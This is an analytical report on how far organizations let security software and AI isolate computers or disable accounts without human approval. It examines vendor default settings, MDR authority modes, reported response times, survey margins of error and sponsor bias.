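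All four vendors know how isolation affects a computer, but they chose different default settings for it. A customer's setting may therefore reflect the vendor's view of the risk more than the customer's.

### Opt-in and opt-out rates

An opt-in rate applies only to an action that is off by default. For an action that is on by default, the corresponding figure is the opt-out rate, the share of eligible customers who have switched it off. Subtracting the opt-out rate from 100% gives the share who left the action on, which is not equivalent to another product's opt-in rate, the share who switched it on.

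Suppose a product has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 are keen on automatic isolation, 50 are firmly against it, and 850 never open the settings page. If isolation is off by default, the opt-in rate is 10%. If it is on by default, the opt-out rate is 5% and 95% of customers have isolation on, even though their opinions are the same.

The opt-in and opt-out rates show roughly how many customers wanted the action, or objected to it, enough to change the setting. Neither rate is much evidence of what the 850 thought, since they might have approved, objected or not known that the setting existed. The 95% is an accurate measure of what software may do on customers' computers, but a nearly worthless measure of trust in automation.

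Microsoft requires customers to open a support case to opt out of attack disruption. This would discourage some of them, so the opt-out rate would probably be lower than if they could use a checkbox. The rate also wouldn't include customers who keep the feature but exempt their servers.

Rates can also change without any customer making a new decision. As ThreatDown extends automatic isolation to older accounts, the share of accounts with it switched on will rise. A reader who saw only two percentages a year apart might conclude that security teams had become more willing to let software act.

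### Authority given to managed services

An MDR provider needs permission before it acts on a customer's systems, and customers generally settle this when they set up the service. Sophos' *MDR threat response* offers them three modes:

- Authorize: Sophos's team contains threats by itself and tells the customer what it did.
- Collaborate: the team investigates and recommends actions, but needs written permission before it takes any.
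- Notify Only: the team sends notifications, does limited investigation and can't contain anything.

Sophos strongly recommends one of the first two. Customers who choose Collaborate can also tick a box that lets the team act as it would under Authorize if it has phoned every contact they named and nobody has responded.

If a Collaborate customer has ticked the box, a ransomware attack at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may end much as it would under Authorize, after a delay for the phone calls; otherwise, Sophos has to wait. A published split between the modes would be hard to interpret unless it also showed how many Collaborate customers had ticked the box. The response under Authorize also varies by subscription, because Sophos contains threats for all customers in that mode but fully removes them only for those with MDR Complete.

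Expel asks about individual actions instead. Expel's *About Auto Remediations* lists nine, which a customer's administrator can switch on or off separately:

- On computers, Expel can isolate the machine, stop a process, delete a file, delete a registry key (a Windows setting that malware can use to restart itself) or block a file by its hash, a digital fingerprint.
- On accounts, it can disable the account, force a password reset or deactivate a long-term access key to Amazon's cloud.
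- In email, it can remove a malicious message.

Expel's documentation lists host isolation, account disabling and email purging separately, which none of the recent surveys does. It doesn't give the share of customers using each action, which would help test whether organizations are more cautious about accounts than about email.

The name "auto remediation" is also easy to misread. An Expel analyst decides whether to act and the software carries out the decision, so the action isn't autonomous, but the analyst doesn't have to ask anyone at the customer. Two managers at the same customer could therefore answer a survey differently. One might say that isolation is automatic because nobody at their company approves it, and the other that it needs human approval because an Expel analyst approves it.

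In an example from Expel, an alert shows a service account failing to sign in to several servers and then succeeding on one. An analyst confirms that an intruder is moving between servers. Expel's platform then checks whether the customer has approved isolating the server where the activity began. The server belongs to a group that the customer has approved for isolation in this situation, so the analyst triggers it.

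A customer can also rule out isolation for a business-critical server but let Expel stop a process on it, which is the kind of narrower action that the payment account called for. The customer can list files, processes, computers or mailboxes that certain automated actions must not touch, and Expel leaves those actions on them to the customer's own staff.

Expel sets some limits of its own. It deactivates a cloud access key but won't delete or replace it, because it considers those steps more destructive and possibly premature. It generally acts only after declaring an incident, although for phishing it can also remove email during an investigation.

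An enabled action may cover only part of a company. According to Expel's *Enable an Auto Remediation in Workbench*, the administrator chooses which connected security devices each action applies to. If a company with two EDR products allowed isolation through only one, Expel could still reasonably count it as having enabled host isolation.

Huntress' customers are hard to count for a different reason. Some are IT firms that manage many client organizations through one account. According to Huntress' *Isolated Host Exclusion*, these partners can exempt particular computers or whole organizations from isolation. In *Huntress Managed Response settings at organizational level*, Swift (2024) asked to be able to adjust isolation and several other response settings for each organization, and a commenter explained that clients have different tolerances. One account with isolation switched on might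 manage forty dental practices but isolate computers at only thirty-nine, because one has refused. An opt-in rate per account could therefore differ greatly from a rate per client.

Providers are also offering a wider range of actions. Rapid7's *Deepening the MDR Partnership* (2025) announced that its MDR service would now carry out active remediation with its Velociraptor software. A customer that agreed to containment some years ago hasn't necessarily agreed to remediation, so figures for "customers who let their provider respond" may not be comparable from year to year.

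### Counts of cases and incidents

Some vendors publish how often their software acts. The most prominent recent figure is from Sophos, whose AI closed 52% of all cases in its MDR service without human intervention, according to twelve months of data reported in Futurum Group's *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?* The service has 40,000 customers.

The 52% is a share of cases, so it doesn't show how many Sophos customers let AI respond to attacks. A customer with hundreds of cases counts for far more than one with two. AI can also close a case without taking any response action, if it concludes that the alert was harmless. In Collaborate mode, Sophos's team needs written permission before it acts, so the cases that AI closes for those customers presumably include many with nothing to contain.

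Sophos also decides which cases the AI may handle. Sophos (2026) describes AI as handling the volume while senior analysts concentrate on cases that need judgment. If Sophos gave the AI more kinds of routine cases, the 52% figure would rise even if no customer changed modes.

Microsoft's count is larger and harder to interpret. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft's researchers report that Defender for Endpoint disrupts about 35,000 incidents a month. The article doesn't give the number of customers involved or the number of incidents the software could have disrupted but didn't. The count would grow if Microsoft gained customers or attackers became more active, even if no customer changed which actions it permits. It also combines different actions, because disrupting an incident might mean containing an account, a computer or both.

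Rankings of the most-used playbooks would need similar care. A playbook that looks up an internet address could run on nearly every alert, while one that isolates a computer should run only when an attack looks real, so isolation would rank near the bottom even if every customer had switched it on.

### Rates that vendors could publish

Microsoft, Sophos and Expel explain their settings thoroughly, but none of the documentation described here gives the share of customers using each one. Darktrace comes slightly closer, saying that many organizations start its response product in a mode that requires human confirmation and switch to fully autonomous mode within weeks. It doesn't say how many. Customers can also limit the product to certain times, devices or events, so those that switch may still restrict when and where it acts on its own. The 14% in Darktrace's survey doesn't measure customers'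 settings either, because it comes from security professionals' answers about AI in general.

Some of these vendors almost certainly have the data. Huntress must have known which accounts had opted out during the beta, because it switched on all the others. Expel reports its response times separately for incidents where auto remediation was enabled, so it can tell which customers had it on. Microsoft receives a written request, with a reason, from every customer that opts out of attack disruption.

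Microsoft says that customers using full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower automation levels, a comparison that required knowing which level each customer used. The 40% refers to malware removed, though it can be mistaken for a share of customers. Microsoft's documentation attributes the figure to data from "the past year", and Everywan quoted it from there in August 2026, but israelcohen had used almost the same sentence in January 2021.

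Vendors' reasons for not publishing the rates are a matter of guesswork. A low opt-in rate might suggest that customers don't trust the feature, while a high rate for a feature that is on by default wouldn't impress anyone who understands how defaults affect usage. A more innocent possibility is that "the share using automatic isolation" has no single correct value.

### An invented example: one provider, several rates

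The MDR provider and customers in the following example are invented, but the incident numbers are based on real averages. Expel (2026) reports that in 2025 its customers with up to 1,000 employees averaged 6.3 incidents each, those with up to 10,000 averaged 23.8, and larger ones averaged 67.8. About 29% of all incidents began on computers, and most of the rest involved accounts. The example rounds these figures to 6, 24, 68 and 30%.

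The provider has 100 customers. Eighty are small, with 250 computers each, and 70 of them allow automatic isolation on every computer. Fifteen are medium-sized, with 4,000 computers each, and eight of them allow it on laptops, which make up half of their computers. Five are large, with 24,000 computers each, and two of them allow it on a test group of 500. Incidents are spread evenly across each customer's computers.

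| Customer size | Customers with isolation on | Computers covered | Incidents on covered computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 of 80 | 17,500 of 20,000 | 126 of 144 |
| Medium | 8 of 15 | 16,000 of 60,000 | 29 of 108 |
| Large | 2 of 5 | 1,000 of 120,000 | 1 of 102 |
| All | 80 of 100 (80%) | 34,500 of 200,000 (17%) | 156 of 354 (44%) |

The provider could truthfully announce that 80% of its customers have enabled automatic isolation, even though the software is allowed to isolate only 17% of the computers the provider looks after. The figures differ because most of the customers are small companies that together own few of the computers, and because the larger companies that enabled isolation did so on only some of their machines.

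The share of incidents falls in between because small companies have more incidents per computer. The share also depends on which incidents the provider counts. Isolating a computer does little about a stolen password, and if the provider included incidents on accounts and in the cloud, the total would be 1,180 and the 156 would be 13% of it.

Now suppose the provider's analysts use isolation in 40 of the 156 incidents where they could, because antivirus software had already removed the malware in the others. Isolation then ran in 11% of the incidents on computers, and at no more than 40 of the 80 customers that had enabled it. Someone who looked only at the action log would think at least half of those customers had isolation switched off.

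Real providers may well see the same pattern. Expel's median customer had three incidents of any kind in 2025, and about one of those would have been on a computer if the customer's mix of incidents matched the overall proportions. Many customers could therefore allow automatic isolation for a year without it ever running.

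## Reported response times as a check

Security managers may define "fully automated" differently, but they should roughly agree on how long a response takes. Software that can act without approval can isolate a computer or disable an account within seconds of classifying activity as an attack. A person who has to read the alert, understand it and approve the action will usually need at least a minute or two, and far longer if they are asleep. The share of organizations that respond within seconds should therefore roughly indicate how many let software contain attacks without approval.

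A response within seconds almost certainly ran without approval, because hardly anyone can judge an alert that fast. A slower response is much weaker evidence that someone approved it, because something else may have caused the delay.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

In both editions of its Detection and Response Survey, SANS asked, "How quickly can your organization typically respond to confirmed threats?" It defined this as the time between "initial detection and scoping/containment". Lemon gives the answers for both years:

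| Typical response time | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | 8% | 3% |
| Within minutes | 41% | 40% |
| Within hours | 33% | 38% |
| Within a day | 8% | 8% |
| Multiple days | 5% | 5% |
| Unknown or unsure | 5% | 6% |

The 2025 survey had about 300 respondents, so the 3% who reported typical response times of seconds are roughly nine people, and the 13% who called their automated response fully integrated are about 39. Even if all nine are among the 39, the other 30, or about three-quarters, typically take longer. Either a person is involved somewhere at most of these organizations, or their software needs more time than the inference assumes.

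The gap was narrower in 2024, when 8% reported responding within seconds and 16% called their automated response fully integrated. Even then, at least half of those with fully integrated response didn't report responding within seconds.

The fall from 8% to 3% is larger than chance alone would usually produce in samples of this size. Lemon suggests that incidents have become more complex, so teams must check and scope them carefully before acting. Full automation did not fall as steeply, which is evidence against the possibility that organizations withdrew permission from their software. The fall may also reflect different kinds of organization in the two samples.

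### Why automatic containment can take minutes or hours

Vendors' own figures show that software acting alone often takes too long for the "seconds" bracket. Sophos reports 89 seconds from the creation of a case to a fully automated response in its MDR service. That figure covers only the cases its AI has authority to resolve, and it excludes any delay between the first suspicious signal and the creation of the case. A Sophos customer who knew this figure could reasonably answer "within minutes". Microsoft employee eyalh (2026) likewise writes in *Disrupt AWS attacks automatically in Microsoft Sentinel* that attack disruption stops attacks "in minutes", although the feature needs no approval.

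ReliaQuest (2026), which sells AI for security operations, reports an average containment time of four minutes with AI and automation and 16 hours without automation. The four minutes may include some human action. In its *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026), the company says playbook automation "still depends on human follow-through", and it doesn't say how many of the four-minute cases involved an approval.

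The 16-hour figure is also a poor measure of how fast people work. For 2024, ReliaQuest reported 6.3 hours without automation and as little as three minutes with it. Analysts probably didn't start taking two and a half times as long within a year. As customers automate the simple cases, analysts are left with the difficult ones, which would raise the manual average even if nobody worked more slowly. ReliaQuest is inconsistent about whether 16 hours is the average or the upper limit.

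Scoping causes a bigger problem. It means finding out which computers, accounts and data an attack has reached, and SANS put it in the same question as containment. Here is how four invented companies might answer after an attack on one laptop:

| Company | What happens after the first alert | Human approval? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software isolates the laptop in five seconds; an analyst spends three hours on scoping | No | Seconds or hours |
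| B | Software gathers evidence for two minutes, then isolates the laptop | No | Minutes |
| C | Software proposes isolation at once; an analyst approves it four minutes later | Yes | Minutes |
| D | Software proposes isolation at 2 a.m.; an analyst approves it at 8 a.m. | Yes | Hours |

Companies B and C report the same response time, although only C requires approval. Company A allows as much autonomy as any of them, but if its manager includes the time spent on scoping, its reported response time looks like company D's.

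Many organizations probably resemble company A in being slow at scoping. In a survey of 512 organizations, Permiso, an identity security vendor, found that only 29% can establish an attack's blast radius (everything the attacker could reach) within minutes, while the rest take hours or days. Digital IT News' *Axiad Blind Spots Report Reveals Gaps in Identity Risk Readiness* gives 43% for a compromised account with high privileges. Respondents at the slower organizations who answered SANS with scoping in mind would have had to choose "hours" or longer, however fast the software contained the attack.

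When the CyberEdge survey for Illumio asked about containment alone, 17% said they can isolate a compromised workload in near real time, compared with Lemon's 3%. "Near real time" is looser than "within seconds", and organizations may be able to respond faster than they typically do, but some of the gap is probably due to the narrower question.

Reported response times may leave out attacks that software blocks immediately. Microsoft distinguishes attack disruption from prevention and blocking, and many SOCs similarly distinguish incidents from blocked files. Suppose antivirus software quarantines 990 malicious files in a month, each within a second, and ten others get through and take an analyst two hours each. When SANS asked about confirmed threats, the SOC manager would probably think of the ten and answer "within hours", even though software handled 99% of the malicious files by itself.

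Finally, many of the answers are estimates. In Lemon's survey, 62% of respondents said they track mean time to respond, down from 67% in 2024, and 16% track no performance measures. Since 94% gave a typical time, at least 32% apparently did so without tracking the average. Similarly, in the 2026 SANS SOC survey, SOCs most often report the number of incidents handled (70%), and Crowley urges them to report the time from detection to containment instead.

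An organization that does track its response time may measure it up to when an analyst first opens the alert, when the software isolates the machine, or when the SOC closes the case. The word "typically" also means that a respondent must give one answer for a year of very different incidents. A company whose software isolates laptops in seconds may still report how long it takes to respond to stolen passwords, if those are most of its incidents.

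### Attacks on accounts

Another SANS survey covers attacks that use stolen or misused accounts. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations detect such attacks within 24 hours and 55% contain them in that time. The summary gives no sample size, but Petri's *Non‑Human Identities Are Becoming a Prime Target in Identity Attacks* mentions "hundreds" of professionals. About 85% of respondents were in the United States, and the largest group worked at organizations with 100 to 1,000 employees. Sponsors paid for the research but had no part in the design or analysis.

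Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, concludes that organizations have learned to hear the alarm but not to put out the fire. The figures are less dramatic than that. An organization can't contain an attack within a day without having detected it within that day, so the 55% should all be among the 68%. About four in five of the organizations that detect attacks within a day therefore also contain them within it. (This assumes that both windows start when the attack does. If respondents started the containment clock at detection, the two groups could overlap less.)

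A 24-hour window is much too long to show whether a company automates its response. The 55% would include both a company whose software disables an account in five seconds and one whose analyst does it several hours later. A company that disables accounts automatically could also fall outside the 55% if it doesn't detect the attack until the third day.

The remaining 13% are more informative, since they detect attacks within a day but don't contain them within a day. Few of them can be letting software contain most account attacks automatically. But the delay between detection and containment may be anything from an hour, if detection took nearly a full day, to several weeks.

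Disabling a compromised account instantly may not contain the attack in seconds, because the attacker's access token can remain valid afterward. One respondent might report the time until the software disables the account, and another the time until the token expires.

Some of the reported response times must also be expectations rather than measurements. Over the previous twelve months, 55% of organizations had suffered at least one identity attack that led to unauthorized access, and the others may have had no recent intrusion to time. (This figure is separate from the 55% that contain attacks within a day.)

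A larger survey reports better results. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), based on 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, reports that only 14% of breached organizations failed to detect and stop their most significant identity attack before it did damage. But it also puts the median cost of fixing a breach at $750,000, so respondents must have defined damage narrowly. The question also concerns the outcome rather than response time, and a slow team can stop an attack before it does damage through luck.

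### Do two-thirds of threats need manual resolution?

Woollacott reported in September 2026 that 68% of threat detections need a person to resolve them, which seems consistent with few organizations responding in seconds. The figure comes from a May survey in which ExtraHop (2026) and the research firm Censuswide questioned 1,803 security and IT decision-makers in seven countries, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees.

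ExtraHop's report doesn't contain the 68% figure. It puts the average level of manual intervention at 42% for detection, 43% for triage, 49% for investigation and 47% for response. Response is only five percentage points more manual than detection, so a highly manual response stage can't explain the gap between 68% and the overall average of 45%.

The 68% may be a misreading of another result. About 17% of respondents said their analysts spend less than a quarter of their time on proactive work, and 51% said a quarter to a half, so 68% reported that analysts spend no more than half their time this way. Somebody could have misread that as analysts spending 68% of their day on reactive work, which Woollacott also reports, and then as 68% of detections. This is a guess, but nothing else in the report matches the 68%.

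The 47% for response is the better figure, though its meaning is also uncertain. ExtraHop's report labels it as manual effort, in which case a person might approve every action while software did about half the work. ExtraHop's *2026 Cybersecurity Statistics and Threat Trends* (2026) describes response as needing manual intervention 47% of the time, which would mean that software handles the other 53% of responses alone. The press release from ExtraHop (2026) lists the percentages directly after a statement about "the majority of respondents", so a reader could also take 47% as a share of organizations.

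ExtraHop also reports that the average time from an alert's initial detection to "full resolution or containment" is about two weeks, and 2.4 weeks in the United States. By contrast, 81% of Lemon's respondents typically respond within hours or faster. Both findings can be true because resolution can include rebuilding machines and restoring services, which takes far longer than isolating a computer. In industrial organizations, for example, SANS Institute (2025) found that almost one incident in five took more than a month to remediate fully.

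Averages also overstate the typical time when a few cases take much longer than the rest. If 90 of 100 alerts took an hour and the other ten took 20 weeks, the average would be about two weeks. Similarly, in ExtraHop's ransomware figures, attackers had access for 2.4 weeks on average, but half of the respondents said three days or less. The reported two-week average is therefore not evidence that the usual containment action waits two weeks for approval.

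### How much of the inference survives

The 3% is still useful as a rough minimum for the share of organizations whose typical response runs without approval, but it rests on about nine people, so a few careless answers would change it noticeably. The 43% who answered "seconds" or "minutes" would be a rough maximum if every respondent had timed containment alone. Many probably included scoping, so that limit is unreliable too.

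The range from 3% to 43% is too wide to show which survey estimate of autonomy is right. The figures also describe typical responses, and an organization may let software isolate laptops at night but still handle most incidents by hand. The low share reporting response times in seconds is therefore compatible with 10% to 20% of organizations letting AI take some response actions alone, and with many more letting software take them under fixed rules.

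The timing data are more useful for testing the stronger claim that "fully" automated organizations contain attacks as soon as they detect them. Most evidently don't, or at least don't complete what they regard as the response that quickly. To show whether people or software cause the delay, a survey would need separate questions about when the tool classified the activity as malicious, when the first containment action ran and whether anyone approved it. Vendors could probably get the answers from their logs, since Sophos can already identify its fully automated responses and time them to the second.

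## How reliable the figures are

The 3% who reported responding within seconds in 2025 were only about nine people in Lemon's sample, and several other figures rest on groups not much larger. Readers can calculate how much of a result might be due to chance, but it is harder to allow for who answered, who paid for the survey and whether respondents later did what they said they planned.

### What chance alone could explain

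Even a perfectly random sample will usually miss the true share by a few points. About 95 of every 100 such samples would land within the 95% margin of error of the true share. For a share *p* among *n* people, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In the Tines survey in Cybersecurity Dive, 26% of 70 people said they use AI for containment. With a sample that small, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 16% to 36%.

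The gap between detection and containment is much more reliable, because the same 70 people answered both parts. Tines doesn't say how many of the 18 who use AI for containment also use it for detection. If none of them do, which is the least favorable case, the 38-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points. So even this small survey is good evidence that people like its respondents use AI more for detection than for containment.

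| Figure | People | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tines: AI for containment, 26% | 70 | 16% to 36% |
| Tines: AI with autonomy to act on some decisions, 9% | 70 | 4% to 17% |
| Bromiley, 2019: address blocking fully automated, 22.5% | About 89 | 14% to 31% |
| Lemon, 2025: automated response "fully" integrated, 13% | About 300 | 9% to 17% |
| BlinkOps, 2025: plan automated isolation, 43% | About 1,000 | 40% to 46% |
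| Darktrace, 2026: AI acts alone on some remediation, 14% | 1,540 | 12% to 16% |

These ranges show only the minimum uncertainty, because none of the surveys drew a random sample of all organizations. Tines notes that its findings describe its respondents, not the industry.

The table's figure of 89 respondents is inferred from the published percentages. The smallest percentage on the 2019 chart of response steps is 1.1%. If that is one person, between 87 and 95 people answered. Within that range, only 89 can produce the chart's 22.5% (20 people), and it fits the other 43 percentages too. A total of 178 would also work, but only if every count on the chart were even. About 270 people took part in the survey, so it seems that two-thirds of them skipped the question most relevant to this report.

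So few people answered that the changes since 2018 are weak evidence of a real shift. Bromiley welcomes an 11-point fall in manual address blocking, but the margin of error on that change would be about 11 points even if all 452 of the 2018 respondents had answered, and 12 if only half had. The two six-point rises in manual work have a margin of error of at least 11 points.

The same problem affects the fall in "fully" automated response from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. The margin of error for a difference between two samples combines the uncertainty in both. With 400 and 300 respondents, it is 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84/400 + 0.13 × 0.87/300), or about five points, so the result is consistent with anything from an eight-point fall to a two-point rise.

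The 2024 sample was probably slightly smaller than the "almost 400" respondents Lemon reports, because the percentages for two of the questions about response fit exactly 348 answers. The difference barely changes the margin of error. Each survey would need more than 1,000 respondents for a three-point change to be distinguishable from chance.

The security vendor OPSWAT lists "Full Automation Adoption Drops" among the key findings and adds that only a fraction of organizations trust fully automated response. But SANS asked respondents whether they had integrated automated response, not whether they trusted it. A company might trust the software but lack the staff to set it up.

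Some changes do pass the test. The five-point fall in responses within seconds, for example, has a margin of only about 3.5 points.

### Why 1,540 respondents are not enough

A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. Darktrace's sample is 22 times the size of Tines's, and its margin of error is under two points, but that margin doesn't account for bias in who was surveyed. If 10% of organizations let AI act alone, but 14% of the people a survey tends to reach would say theirs does, a survey of 1,540 such people would give about 14%, plus or minus two points. A survey of 15,400 would still give about 14%, but the margin would shrink to half a point, which would give readers more confidence in the wrong number.

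Darktrace's sample differs from organizations in general in at least two ways. All respondents worked at organizations with at least 500 employees, and Lemon found that smaller organizations make up much of the group with no automated response. Also, 47% of respondents were directors, managers or team leads and 29% were executives, while only 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders.

The effect of the second skew, in respondents' roles, has limits. Darktrace's figure for high autonomy is 18% among CISOs and 9% among threat analysts and security architects, and any mix of the four roles it reports separately would give an overall figure within that range. If half of the respondents had been analysts and architects, the overall figure would have been about 12.5%. The absence of small organizations could matter more, but Darktrace has no answers from them to reweight.

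### Executives and practitioners

Reweighting also doesn't address whether the answers are accurate. Whether software may isolate a computer without approval depends on the organization, not on who answers the survey, so if CISOs report twice as much autonomy as analysts, some respondents may be wrong.

The nine-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. If the published role shares apply, Darktrace surveyed about 450 executives and 120 analysts, so the gap has a margin of error of about six points. Darktrace suspects that leaders believe they have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners have a more realistic view. It also notes that executives and managers reported above-average use of every type of AI, perhaps because they are more exposed to vendors' hype.

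This is plausible, but nobody compared answers from a CISO and an analyst at the same company. A company of 600 people might have a security chief and no dedicated threat analyst, so the CISOs and analysts may work at different kinds of organization and both be right. An executive may also know about automation in a part of the company where the analyst doesn't work.

A survey for the security vendor Exabeam shows how much the mix of respondents' roles can affect a headline figure. ITPro's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams* reports that 38% of executives were willing to let AI complete tasks independently, compared with 10% of analysts. Digitalisation World gives 29% for all teams. If the sample had contained only those two groups, about two-thirds of it would have been executives. With the same rates in each group, an even split would have given 24%. These answers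 are about willingness, so two people at the same company can answer differently without either being mistaken, unlike in Darktrace's survey.

SANS found a similar gap on governance. In the 2026 AI survey, 50% of senior leaders but 36% of practitioners reported a formal program for managing AI risk. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception because both groups saw identical wording. That rules out a difference in wording as the cause, but the gap could still be due to chance. SANS surveyed 57 leaders, and at most 56 can have answered this question, because no whole number of people out of 57 rounds to 50%. With so few leaders, the margin of error on the 14-point gap is about 14 points.

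Crowley's 2026 SOC survey shows a clearer difference between leaders and practitioners. Among 69 leaders, 59% said management pays close attention to SOC hiring and retention, compared with 32% of practitioners. The margin of error on that 27-point gap is about 12 points. However, leaders were rating management, which invites a flattering answer in a way that reporting a software setting doesn't. Crowley also writes that the gap has appeared every year the question was asked, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that 2026 was the first year with a separate leaders' survey.

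Leaders sometimes report less reliance on AI than practitioners do. Only one leader in the SANS AI survey described the organization's AI as mission-critical, but about five would have if leaders had answered as practitioners did. Subtracting a few points from every executive's answer would therefore be a mistake. A better survey would ask people who can see the settings, ideally two at each organization.

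### Who pays

Darktrace, Tines, BlinkOps, Torq and Prophet Security sell products that automate security work, and all published surveys about it. Vendors also sponsor SANS's surveys. Rapid7 sponsored Lemon's 2025 survey, and six companies sponsored Bromiley's in 2018.

SANS Institute's *2024 Detection & Response Survey* (2024), a brochure for prospective sponsors, lists packages that all included a branded version of the survey paper and contact details for at least 500 people who had opted in. Sponsors could also reuse the material in their own sales and marketing. SANS therefore has a commercial interest in reports that vendors want to circulate, although this arrangement doesn't give sponsors control over the survey answers.

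Some authors also work for security companies. Bromiley, who wrote the 2026 AI survey report, works for Prophet Security, and SANS says Lemon leads MDR at Uptycs. Readers should know about these ties, though they are hard to avoid because SANS instructors are supposed to be working practitioners.

Vendor surveys may overstate enthusiasm for automation. A vendor that recruits respondents through its own contacts will tend to reach people who already like automation. Question wording can also inflate support. In Tines' *Voice of Security* (2026), 92% of respondents said an "intelligent workflow platform" would be very or extremely valuable. Tines sells such a platform, and few people would reject a helpful tool when the question mentions no price.

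Headlines can also overstate survey answers. BlinkOps announces that 81% say AI-driven automation "is now mission-critical", but 38% said it will be critical and 43% said it will be very important. Both groups were talking about the next three to five years.

But low figures for current use also help sellers, because they show how many customers have yet to buy. The automation vendor Swimlane distributes Crowley's survey, and Swimlane's *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* (2026) presents the findings as gaps that "AI-powered automation is built to close", including the gap between using AI and making it part of a defined workflow. Exabeam's chief AI and product officer responded to analysts' low trust in AI by recommending agentic AI, which he said acts without waiting for instructions.

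Even poor reviews of AI can help a vendor sell its product. Prophet Security's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025), a download page for an earlier SANS report, says that AI tools rank among the lowest in satisfaction and that teams often use them "out of the box" without deliberate integration. A reader could conclude that AI doesn't work well, or that they need a better product and help installing it.

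A seller probably benefits most from survey results that show high demand and low use. BlinkOps reports this combination, with 81% considering AI-driven automation important for the future and 6% having fully integrated it. This doesn't make the figures false, but it suggests treating stated plans and enthusiasm differently from current use, because a seller's interest pushes the former upward but could push figures for current use either way. Darktrace sells software that responds to attacks by itself, yet it reported that only 14% of respondents allow AI to do so.

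Vendor and SANS surveys show how much results depend on the question asked. Rapid7 reports that 97% of security professionals in the Omdia survey it commissioned had seen positive outcomes from AI, while 63% of practitioners in the SANS AI survey reported significant shortcomings. The same person could truthfully report both, since a tool may save an analyst two hours a day and still raise a serious false alarm once a month.

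SANS surveys also deserve more trust than a typical vendor survey. SANS designs its own questions and describes the detection and response survey as independent and vendor-neutral. The AI survey's designer was Foster Nethercott, another SANS instructor, not Bromiley. Its report dwells on false positives, misleading guidance and teams that don't measure accuracy, so it doesn't read as promotion for AI.

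SANS has also opened some of its data to outside checking. Crowley promises to post anonymized responses to the 2026 SOC survey, along with the code for analyzing them. The promise is credible because the 2023 data were released, and Crowley (2024) used them in a public talk, *2023 SANS SOC Survey Review*. Crowley also printed the number of people behind individual results in the 2023 report. Similar counts for the 2019 chart would have made it unnecessary to puzzle out its figures. The 2026 data should show how many people answered the question about AI in defined workflows. Lemon and Bromiley make no similar offer in their 2025 and 2026 reports, although those reports cover automated response in the most detail.

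### Plans and later practice

Plans are the least reliable evidence of what organizations allow, and the figures for them are among the highest. In the Tines survey, 91% of respondents, or about 64 people, plan to give AI more autonomy in 2027. That could mean letting it isolate computers without approval, or replacing a tool that only recommends isolation with one that isolates a computer after an analyst clicks a button. The second change still requires approval, so all 64 could carry out their plans without letting AI take any new action on its own.

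BlinkOps asked a more specific question in 2025, and 43% of its respondents planned to use AI agents to isolate users or devices automatically. But only 27% were ready to let AI operate autonomously in core parts of their security systems, and 52% expected human oversight in high-risk situations. If isolation counts as a core part, at least 16% of respondents planned to use AI agents for it while keeping some human control.

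About a year later, 26% of the Tines respondents used AI for containment. Even the top of that figure's range, 36%, is below BlinkOps' 43%. The Tines figure also includes AI that only recommends containment, so the shortfall in automatic isolation may be larger. Slow installation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 45% of BlinkOps' respondents said a single automation project took nearly three months. However, the surveys had different respondents, and BlinkOps gives no deadline for the plans, so some may still be carried out.

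Lemon's two surveys allow a fairer comparison because they repeat the same questions:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to expand use of AI and machine learning | 67% | 76% |
| Expect the role of automation to increase significantly | 36% | 47% |
| Use machine learning to automate the path from detection to response | 35% | 36% |

The first two increases are larger than chance would usually produce, but the third is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about seven. Respondents' ambitions grew, while the practice closest to automated response did not measurably change. The 67% may still have followed through, because a company that already used machine learning could have expanded it from one playbook to twenty and given the same answer in both years.

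Some plans do seem to be carried out quickly. In the 2025 SANS AI survey, 50% of respondents were actively using AI for security and 9% had no plans to, so the other 41% were presumably planning to or undecided. By 2026, active use had risen by 28 points. Part of the rise may reflect who took part, since everyone in the 2026 sample worked at an organization that had AI or planned to adopt it. Plans to buy an AI tool may also be easier to carry out than plans to let it act, because letting it act requires agreement from whoever owns the systems it could disrupt.

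The longest record of plans and results is for moving SOCs to the cloud rather than for automated response. In the 2026 SOC survey, 24% of respondents ran their SOC on cloud-based services, and 34% expected to within 12 months. Crowley warns against taking the 34% figure at face value, because for three editions in a row more respondents have planned such a move than have made it. He blames unresolved questions about where data may be stored, who will run the new tools and how they will work with older systems.

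Crowley doesn't publish the planned and actual figures for the earlier years, so readers can't calculate what fraction of plans succeeded and apply it to Tines's 91%. Even with those figures, the comparison would be loose, because moving a SOC to the cloud is a long technical project, while an administrator can switch on automatic isolation in minutes once everyone has agreed to it.
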